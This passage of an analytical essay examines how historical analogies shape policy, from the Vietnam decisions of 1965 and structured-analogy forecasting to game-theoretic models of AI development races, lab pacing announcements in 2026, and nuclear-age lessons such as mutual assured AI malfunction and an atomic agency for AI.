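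Experiments may also understate how much metaphors affect people in real politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, found that scholars who analyse political texts usually study harsher and more extreme metaphors than experimenters do. But those scholars don't randomly assign readers to different wordings, so their work is weaker evidence about what a metaphor causes.

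### The Vietnam decisions of 1965

Nobody can rerun a government's decision with a different comparison, so the evidence from real policy is less certain. Thibodeau and Boroditsky retell a case described by the criminologist George Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that could have prevented some of the attacks, but they kept it secret so they could set traps. Kelling argued that thinking of themselves as hunters had made the officers forget their duty to protect the community. He may be right, but detectives also have practical reasons, unrelated to any metaphor, to keep information from a suspect.

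The best-known study of analogies in government faces the same difficulty. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether historical comparisons shape American decisions to go to war or mainly help leaders to justify them. He concentrated on 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson began the sustained bombing of communist North Vietnam and then sent large numbers of troops to defend the South. Three comparisons ran through the debate:

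- **Korea.** In 1950 the communist North invaded the South. American-led forces saved the South, but China entered the war when they advanced towards its border.
- **Munich.** Giving way to an aggressor in 1938 had led to a larger war.
- **Dien Bien Phu.** In 1954 Vietnamese communist forces captured a French garrison there, which effectively ended French rule in Vietnam.

Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials. Officials also used analogies behind closed doors, where they would have had little reason to do so if analogies were only material for speeches. At a White House meeting in July 1965, for example, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to South Vietnam as ambassador, likened hesitation over the war to the West's indolence at Munich.

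Khong's more interesting evidence concerns the kind of war that Johnson chose. Johnson's advisers had discussed options from withdrawal to a much heavier bombing campaign. The lesson of Munich, like the general aim of containing communism, could justify any of the forceful options. The lesson of Korea was more specific. It was to defend the South but increase the pressure on the North gradually, without threatening its survival, so that China wouldn't intervene again. Johnson's policy closely matched this lesson. Khong thinks a comparison that officials had only added afterwards would be unlikely to fit the details so well.

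George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, had attacked the comparison of Vietnam with Korea in a memorandum of October 1964. In Korea, he pointed out, the United States had a United Nations mandate and many allies fighting alongside it. South Korea had a stable government, and the enemy had sent an army openly across the border. South Vietnam's governments kept collapsing, its people were worn out by years of war, and its enemy relied on insurgents and gradual infiltration. These differences were critical because the United States had succeeded in Korea by helping a functioning state push back an invading army.

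Most of Ball's colleagues kept using the comparison. Khong explained this with psychological research showing that people tend to choose analogies for their surface similarities and then interpret new information to fit them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later explained the power of an early metaphor in much the same way.

A sceptic can read the same record differently. Ball relied on the comparison with Dien Bien Phu, and in June 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memorandum criticising it. Bundy argued that France had been fighting to keep a colony and the United States was not. Both men could therefore find the flaws in an analogy when they disliked its conclusion, which suggests that their views on the war may have decided which analogies they examined, rather than the analogies deciding their views.

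Private records don't rule this out, because officials try to persuade one another in private too. Johnson also had reasons unrelated to Korea for limiting the war. He wanted Congress to pass his domestic programme, and China, which bordered North Vietnam, had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. An adviser who had never heard of the Korean War might still have worried about Chinese intervention.

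Leaders find it particularly easy to use Munich to justify a decision they have already made. Johnson cited it publicly as a reason not to conciliate the communists in Vietnam, and Vladimir Putin has cited it to justify aggression against Ukraine. American leaders have invoked it often, and *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (Record, 1998) examines the role of Munich and Vietnam in American decisions about using force since 1945. In surveys, Americans who favour military intervention abroad tend to prefer comparisons with the Second World War to comparisons with Vietnam, but that correlation doesn't show whether the comparison or the opinion came first.

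Khong's evidence makes it likely that the comparison with Korea helped make gradual escalation look safe and the war look winnable. It does not show that Johnson would have withdrawn if nobody had mentioned Korea. Ball's memorandum also shows that a good list of differences can fail to change a policy. The scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May later urged officials to draw up such lists routinely.

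### Comparisons that improve forecasts

Comparisons can also improve people's judgement. In 2007 the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong published a test of a method they called structured analogies. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel over water, and asked which of several possible decisions the parties would make. Experts who relied on their judgement alone were right 32 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

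Other experts had to list as many similar conflicts as they could, rate how similar each one was to the new conflict, and match each one's outcome to one of the new conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time.

Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two comparisons and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may just have known more about the subject, so the result doesn't prove that a second comparison helps. The test also covered only eight conflicts.

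Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer made a similar case for business decisions in 2012. They found that private-equity investors expected higher returns from a deal they were considering than from past deals they judged comparable. In a second study, they forecast film revenues from a wide set of earlier films, giving more weight to the most similar ones, so that no single famous hit or flop could dominate the forecast.

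Green and Armstrong's procedure also made it harder for experts to use a comparison to get the answer they wanted. The experts had to write down the similarities and the outcomes, and someone else worked out the forecast. Johnson's advisers, by contrast, argued from a few famous cases that each side chose for itself.

Both methods need past cases whose outcomes are known. There are plenty of pay disputes and films, but no society has yet lived with AI systems far more capable than people. A forecaster therefore has to use less similar cases, and the forecast depends heavily on which of them are similar enough to belong in the reference class.

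### What people compare AI with

Most people don't describe AI in the terms that dominate arguments about its risks. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

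The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain (10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), and an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each). None of the 20 groups was a race, a weapon or an epidemic. But Cheng and colleagues had asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and someone who thinks it works like a calculator can also believe that the United States and China are racing to build it. The survey therefore doesn't show that the public rejects the comparison with an arms race.

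Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share of answers that treated AI as human-like rose by 34 per cent. People's metaphors were also related to their trust in AI. Age, sex, ethnicity, survey date and how much people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to 15 per cent, and adding measures of how warm, competent and human-like the metaphors were raised it to 21 per cent.

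Cheng and colleagues did not treat these links as causal. People who already trust AI may be more likely to call it a friend. The last answers also date from August 2024, before AI agents that can work alone for hours became common, and people who use such agents may now choose different comparisons.

Researchers would have to vary the wording at random, as they did with crime, to test whether comparisons change views on AI policy. An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation describes calls for "an FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines, and for "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade association, which rates films. These two phrases would suit such a test. The essay argues that the FDA comparison suggests government inspection and approval, while the MPAA comparison suggests that companies should regulate themselves. That is plausible, but the essay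 offers no experimental evidence that either phrase changes people's views.

A useful test would include a neutral phrase and settle in advance which answers count as support for regulation, since the crime experiments had problems with both. In the 91 political experiments, metaphorical ideas had an effect of 0.11 standard deviations on topics in science and education, about half their effect on other topics (0.23). The test would also need roughly 1,300 people for each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

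None of these experiments tested how specialists reason about AI risk. Most participants were students and members of the public, who had far less reason than specialists to examine a comparison closely. Specialists may be harder to sway with a single word, but they can still use analogies badly. Johnson's advisers did so despite knowing a great deal about Korea, and the experts in Green and Armstrong's study barely beat chance until they had to write their comparisons down.

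## Is AI development an arms race?

People who call AI development an arms race usually conclude from the Cold War that rivals who fear falling behind will cut safety, even though all of them would be better off if everyone held back. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two such races, one among a handful of companies and another between the United States and China, and calls both "barely controlled".

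The security dilemma is a common explanation for arms races. A country that feels threatened buys missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure that the missiles are only for defence, so it buys some too, and the first country ends up less safe. This can happen even if neither country wants a war. AI can create the same problem, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in another country's software.

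Fear of a rival doesn't by itself explain why anyone would skimp on safety, since an accident would hurt them too. We need to know when the benefits of cutting safety outweigh the risks to the developer before we can apply the conclusion to AI.

### A game for two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 10, and each can either take safety precautions or skip them. If both do the same, they share the prize, 5 each. A lab that skips precautions while the other takes them finishes first and gets all 10. But skipping can cause a disaster that costs each lab 20. The chance of this is p if one lab skips and 2p if both do, so each lab loses 20p or 40p on average. Lab A's results look like this, and Lab B's are the mirror image:

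| | Lab B takes precautions | Lab B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes precautions** | 5 | 0 − 20p |
| **Lab A skips them** | 10 − 20p | 5 − 40p |

Lab A wins an extra 5 by skipping precautions, whether lab B takes them or also skips them (if B skips, A gets 5 instead of nothing). In both cases, skipping adds 20p to A's expected loss from a disaster. Skipping is therefore the better choice for A as long as 20p is less than 5, which means p is below 25 per cent.

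At a p of 10 per cent, both labs skip precautions and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by both taking them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 per cent, a lab that skips alone gets 4 instead of 5, so both take precautions without any treaty or law. The labs are rivals for the same prize in both cases, and the word "race" fits both equally well, but they act differently because they believe skipping precautions is riskier in the second.

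The labs may estimate p differently. If A puts it at 10 per cent and B at 30, A skips and B doesn't, so the more optimistic lab determines how much danger both face. The labs also consider only their own losses, so they would still skip at any risk below 25 per cent even if a disaster caused the rest of the world a further loss of 1,000.

### Two formal models

The game leaves out how many labs there are, how skilled they are and what they know about one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, included all three in a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It has four rules:

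- Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

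The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all n teams have the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains d × s × e/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

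s = μ / (e × n), or total safety if this comes to more than 1.

Teams therefore take fewer precautions as enmity grows or more teams join. They take more as μ rises, because a team can gain little by taking risks when skill varies widely.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

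| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In a model of the race, the outcome is, surprisingly, safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every capability is public, the leader can stay ahead only by limiting its safety level to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

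That result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. If a small lead improved a team's chances only slightly, publishing everyone's capability could reduce the danger, because teams that learned they were far apart in capability would compete less.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

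In this model, a closer race is sometimes more dangerous and sometimes safer, depending on how hostile the states are and whether the trailing state could win by gambling on technology it barely understands. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win that way, it waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If enmity is high and the gamble has a real chance of working, the trailing state takes it. Catching up then makes everyone safer, because that state can compete without gambling. So a government that wants a safer race can't assume that it should want a longer lead.

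Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In the two-lab game, both labs take precautions when p is 30 per cent, so there is no chance of disaster. If researchers then reduce p to 20 per cent, both labs skip precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 40 per cent. This effect, called risk compensation, arises when rivals have been holding back their most dangerous technology, whereas rivals who are already using it just become safer.

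Both models show what would follow if rivals knew the risks and calculated correctly. They are not evidence about how real labs behave.

### The case against the label

Hatz found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept the term for military AI. The distinction matters because it changes the payoffs. A country is less safe when its rival has more missiles, but it may benefit when its rival has better medicines. Customers also don't all have to buy from the same lab. Suppose that a lab gets 6 of the 10 if it is the only one to skip precautions, and the careful lab gets 4. Skipping precautions now gains a lab only 1, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 5 per cent.

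The objection is weaker if one lab can pull permanently ahead, for example by being the first to automate AI research. That lab would then take nearly the whole prize, and the threshold would go back to about 25 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues made a similar assumption, that the first powerful AI would transform the world. Much of the disagreement over the label "arms race" is about whether any lab can gain such a permanent lead.

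A government could also enforce rules on the race between companies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Congress could bind every American lab at once, while no authority could order both the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm. In the two-lab game, a fine of 6 for skipping precautions would remove the temptation at any level of risk.

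*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of a real race from the risks of talking as if there were one, including the risk that people cut corners. Talk alone could have this effect if it made losing seem worse. Suppose both labs believe that finishing second would be ruinous, so that a lab left behind gets −5 instead of 0. At a p of 30 per cent, a lab that trusts its rival still takes precautions, because skipping them would give it 4 instead of 5. But a lab that expects its rival to skip them now does better by skipping them too (−7 instead of −11). The labs can therefore settle into both taking precautions or both skipping them, depending on what they expect of each other. This version is closer to the security dilemma, since fear is enough to start the race.

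Americans have badly misjudged an arms race before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, officials and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

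An error that large is less likely with AI models that companies have released, because anyone can test them. Unreleased models and military systems are easier to misjudge. The politics of the missile gap are a closer match. The air force and Kennedy stood to gain missiles and votes by warning of a gap, and today some of the people who warn of a race with China also want to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making the case in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. According to Ferguson, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $125 million in a year. The committee argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. This lobbying is a good reason to check the claim, but lobbyists are sometimes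 right, and Chinese companies are competing.

Even if "arms race" is the wrong label, the inference may still hold, because race incentives can exist without weapons. Armstrong and colleagues called their model an arms race, but it doesn't involve weapons, and they said it could apply to any technological race with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They had some reason to stress the pressure, because they were asking the American government to support tools for slowing down together, but they are also unusually well placed to observe it.

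### What the labs did in 2026

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.) Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

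These delays refute the crude version of the inference, that a lab in a race never holds back, but they are compatible with the formal models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities uses its lead to take more safety precautions. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was ahead, it could wait that long without falling behind.

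The six-week delay probably had little effect on the race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used its model to estimate that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

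On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it.

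Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

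Anthropic is asking for a rule at least four times as strict as the one it will follow alone. We would expect this of a lab in a prisoner's dilemma, and it is better evidence of race incentives than anything the company says about them. It isn't conclusive, because Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by Anthropic's offer. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the labs to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. The analogy assumes that the edge is close, which is what he and Amodei disagree about.

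Restraint may also put a lab at less of a disadvantage than it does in the models. In the two-lab game, a lab that takes precautions alone gets none of the prize. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that these rivals then become more interested in it. If he is right, precautions partly offset the disadvantage they create, and a team's score should fall by less than its safety level. He still regards a commercial race to the bottom as "very real".

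On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would make this kind of offer, because it would rather see every lab limited than only itself. A lab that wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up might also make it. It will be easier to tell which explanation fits OpenAI once there is an agreement that would require it to give something up.

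Nobody knows how long either company would have waited without competitors. The public also hears about delays labs announce but not about safety tests they quietly shorten. If a lab held back a model after a rival had overtaken it, that would be stronger evidence against the inference.

### What the governments said

The American government has come closer than the labs to stating outright the conclusion borrowed from the arms race analogy. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, and referred to a national strategy of "global AI dominance". In May, President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. Ferguson quotes him as saying that "we're leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that. In June, Trump signed a weaker version of the order.

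In this case, a leader cited the race as his reason for delaying a safety measure. But the order also had opponents close to the White House, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, and the wider campaign against AI rules has other motives. The race may have been a convenient justification, as the Munich analogy has often been for leaders who had already decided to fight.

The tone changed somewhat in the autumn. Amodei welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory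 journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

AI development could be an arms race despite such warnings. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides can sincerely want mutual restraint and still refuse to hold back first.

In one respect, a country that slows down first gives up less with AI than with missiles. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would be training their own models on the outputs of weaker American ones and would have less advanced algorithms to steal. Soviet missile factories did not depend on American ones in this way. This undermines the claim that every month the United States waits is a month lost to China, at least while Chinese labs are behind and learning from American ones.

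It is uncertain how far that would extend the American lead and how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

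## Which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI?

If the United States and China ever agree to slow AI development, they will face problems that nuclear diplomats have worked on since 1945, such as restraining a rival and checking that it keeps its word. Many writers therefore borrow answers from the nuclear age. Four of the most popular are mutual deterrence, an international agency, inspections and a government crash programme.

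Hatz's review is the best guide to how researchers use this history. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works on AI risk or governance that explicitly drew on the nuclear age, and found more through their references. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory. The remaining 43 fall into four groups:

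| Problem | Nuclear history the researchers use | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a new technology early | Attempts to control the bomb before and just after 1945 | A crisis can briefly make radical proposals possible |
| Security between rival states | Deterrence, arms races, limits on the spread of weapons | Restrict chips, but share AI's benefits with countries that accept the rules |
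| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties | Limit specific capabilities that inspectors can check |
| Safety rules at home | Regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show that risks stay below a set limit |

Besides the general similarities described earlier, these writers often point to the scale of the possible harm. They also cite differences. AI is software, it changes faster than nuclear technology did, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Also, no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

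Critics of the comparison cite the same differences. But Hatz found that writers can borrow nuclear concepts, or take warnings from nuclear policies, without relying on a close likeness. She adds a third such use, widening the range of options that people will discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which gives proposals for international control of AI a respectable precedent.

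This defence doesn't cover transferring a nuclear policy directly to AI, which Hatz writes would require a much closer likeness. Bohr's example shows that leaders can consider a radical plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan would work. The review also can't show how often the comparison helps, because Hatz selected writers who already thought nuclear history offered lessons.

### Learning from failure

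Even a warning drawn from nuclear history may require a close likeness between nuclear weapons and AI. One critical difference is enough to suggest that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. But we can expect a policy that failed for nuclear weapons to fail again only if the cause of that failure is also present in AI.

The usual example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Countries would have given an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose 2021 study Hatz summarises, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers took such ideas seriously. They attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

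Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They draw the lesson that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That lesson is too broad, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to get any, and nearly every country has joined it.

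A narrower lesson that fits both cases is that a country won't agree to stay behind if it expects to catch up soon. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 and tested its own bomb three years later, whereas most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were not close to building one. China's position in AI is more like the Soviet Union's, since its models are close behind American ones.

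Even the narrower lesson comes from very few cases. Stalin might have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, even a fairer one. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they rely on a single history and that the surviving records may be biased. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the making of the bomb, notes that nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise.

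Ord draws his own lesson about secrecy from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, which Soviet spies penetrated despite heavy security at its Los Alamos laboratory. He therefore rejects the idea that developers could leave most safety work until just before they build powerful AI. He argues that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for the work.

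This lesson transfers well because the conditions that helped the spies also exist in AI. Many people have to know the secrets, and rivals have the skills to use them. Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The Soviet Union still needed four years after the first American test to test its own bomb, partly because it had to make plutonium, whereas a thief with a copy of a finished model has no such step to complete.

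### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack because each could still destroy the other after being hit first. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast called this ability to strike back, known as second-strike capability, the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can respond. Victory is worth V, retaliation costs D, and the attack itself costs I. Striking first pays only if

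πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or in other words, V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that D is 100 and I is 1. If a first strike would work nine times in ten, victory has to be worth more than about 12 to justify it. If it would work one time in ten, victory has to be worth more than 910. Missiles on submarines that nobody can find make π, the chance that a first strike works, very small, so hardly any victory would be worth enough to justify one.

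According to the same model, nothing similar restrains a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser couldn't retaliate. Waiting wouldn't make a country safer from a global catastrophe either, because its rival could still cause one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a different restraint, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has four steps:

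1. A country that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other country, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals would rather risk war than let that happen.
3. They would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close, starting with covert interference and moving on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres.
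4. The leading country would rather hold back than lose its project or fight a war.

If all four steps are right, no country makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also borrowed from nuclear policy to keep this arrangement stable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences so that both superpowers would stay vulnerable. Similarly, countries would avoid fortifying their AI projects. They would also build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

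Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make MAD work and doubted that any of them clearly holds for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to them and other critics. The main points of dispute are these:

| Condition | In MAD | Critics' doubt about MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible trigger | Missiles are launched | AI progress is gradual and partly hidden | Fully automated AI research can serve as a red line |
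| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Attackers could disguise themselves | Sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out |
| Surviving retaliation | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether a country could still hit back | Rivals act beforehand, so they don't need to retaliate |
| Time to respond | Warning systems detect the missiles in flight | A breakthrough could take only days or weeks | Most projections put it at months to years |

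Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM can do without two of MAD's most demanding conditions, attribution and retaliation. MAD threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that their case depends on features of AI.

But if the parallel with MAD only helps to explain MAIM, decades without a nuclear war are no evidence that MAIM would be stable. Its supporters have sometimes suggested otherwise. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to the stability of MAD, and that AI may soon follow a parallel course. That argument works only if the conditions that made MAD stable also hold for AI.

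The red line against fully automated AI research is harder to defend, because labs can hand over research to AI a little at a time and there may be no day on which it becomes fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has brought down the power grid. However, a government can tell when its power grid has failed, whereas it may have trouble telling what a rival's AI models are doing inside a data centre.

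Jason Ross Arnold examined the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less money and hardware than its American rivals. False alarms are also possible. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

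Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms, because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose a country watches 20 large projects, one of which is a real bid. Its analysts have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the real one and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about each of the others. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three are wrong.

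It is also unclear whether the threat of sabotage would make the leading country hold back. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND objected that a country loses the same thing whether it stops its own programme or has it sabotaged. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leading country and an attempt costs 5. If sabotage only ends the attempt, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 95 per cent of the time. If sabotage also brings a further loss of 100, for instance through a war, that figure falls to about 48 per cent. So the threat deters much better when it carries a serious risk of war, which is the risk that MAIM is meant to control.

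Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat could steer that rival towards less dangerous methods, force it to spend money on defence and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument, but a more modest one than the claim that nobody would dare to race.

Nuclear deterrence could also protect the projects that MAIM is supposed to threaten. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that an American data centre was too dangerous to attack. One of the RAND critics writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's basic threat "just isn’t credible". According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the danger would grow if projects could resist hacking and other covert sabotage,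 because rivals could then threaten only missile strikes.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM than MAD is, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves liken MAIM to American action against Iran. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, though sabotage was only one of its difficulties. North Korea built one despite the cyberattacks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel have not yet succeeded in destroying Iran's facilities or making it bargain away its programme.

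Iran and North Korea were also much weaker than the United States. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China, both great powers, before they got the bomb in 1949 and 1964, although American officials had discussed striking the Chinese sites. The Soviet Union, facing an American monopoly in 1945, spied on the American programme and hurried to build its own bomb. These cases suggest that a great power in second place in AI might try to copy the leader rather than sabotage it. They don't rule out sabotage, since superintelligence might frighten governments more than the bomb did and data centres might be easier to attack.

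### An atomic agency for AI

António Guterres, then secretary-general of the United Nations, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Klyman and Piliero recount in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also used the agency as a model.

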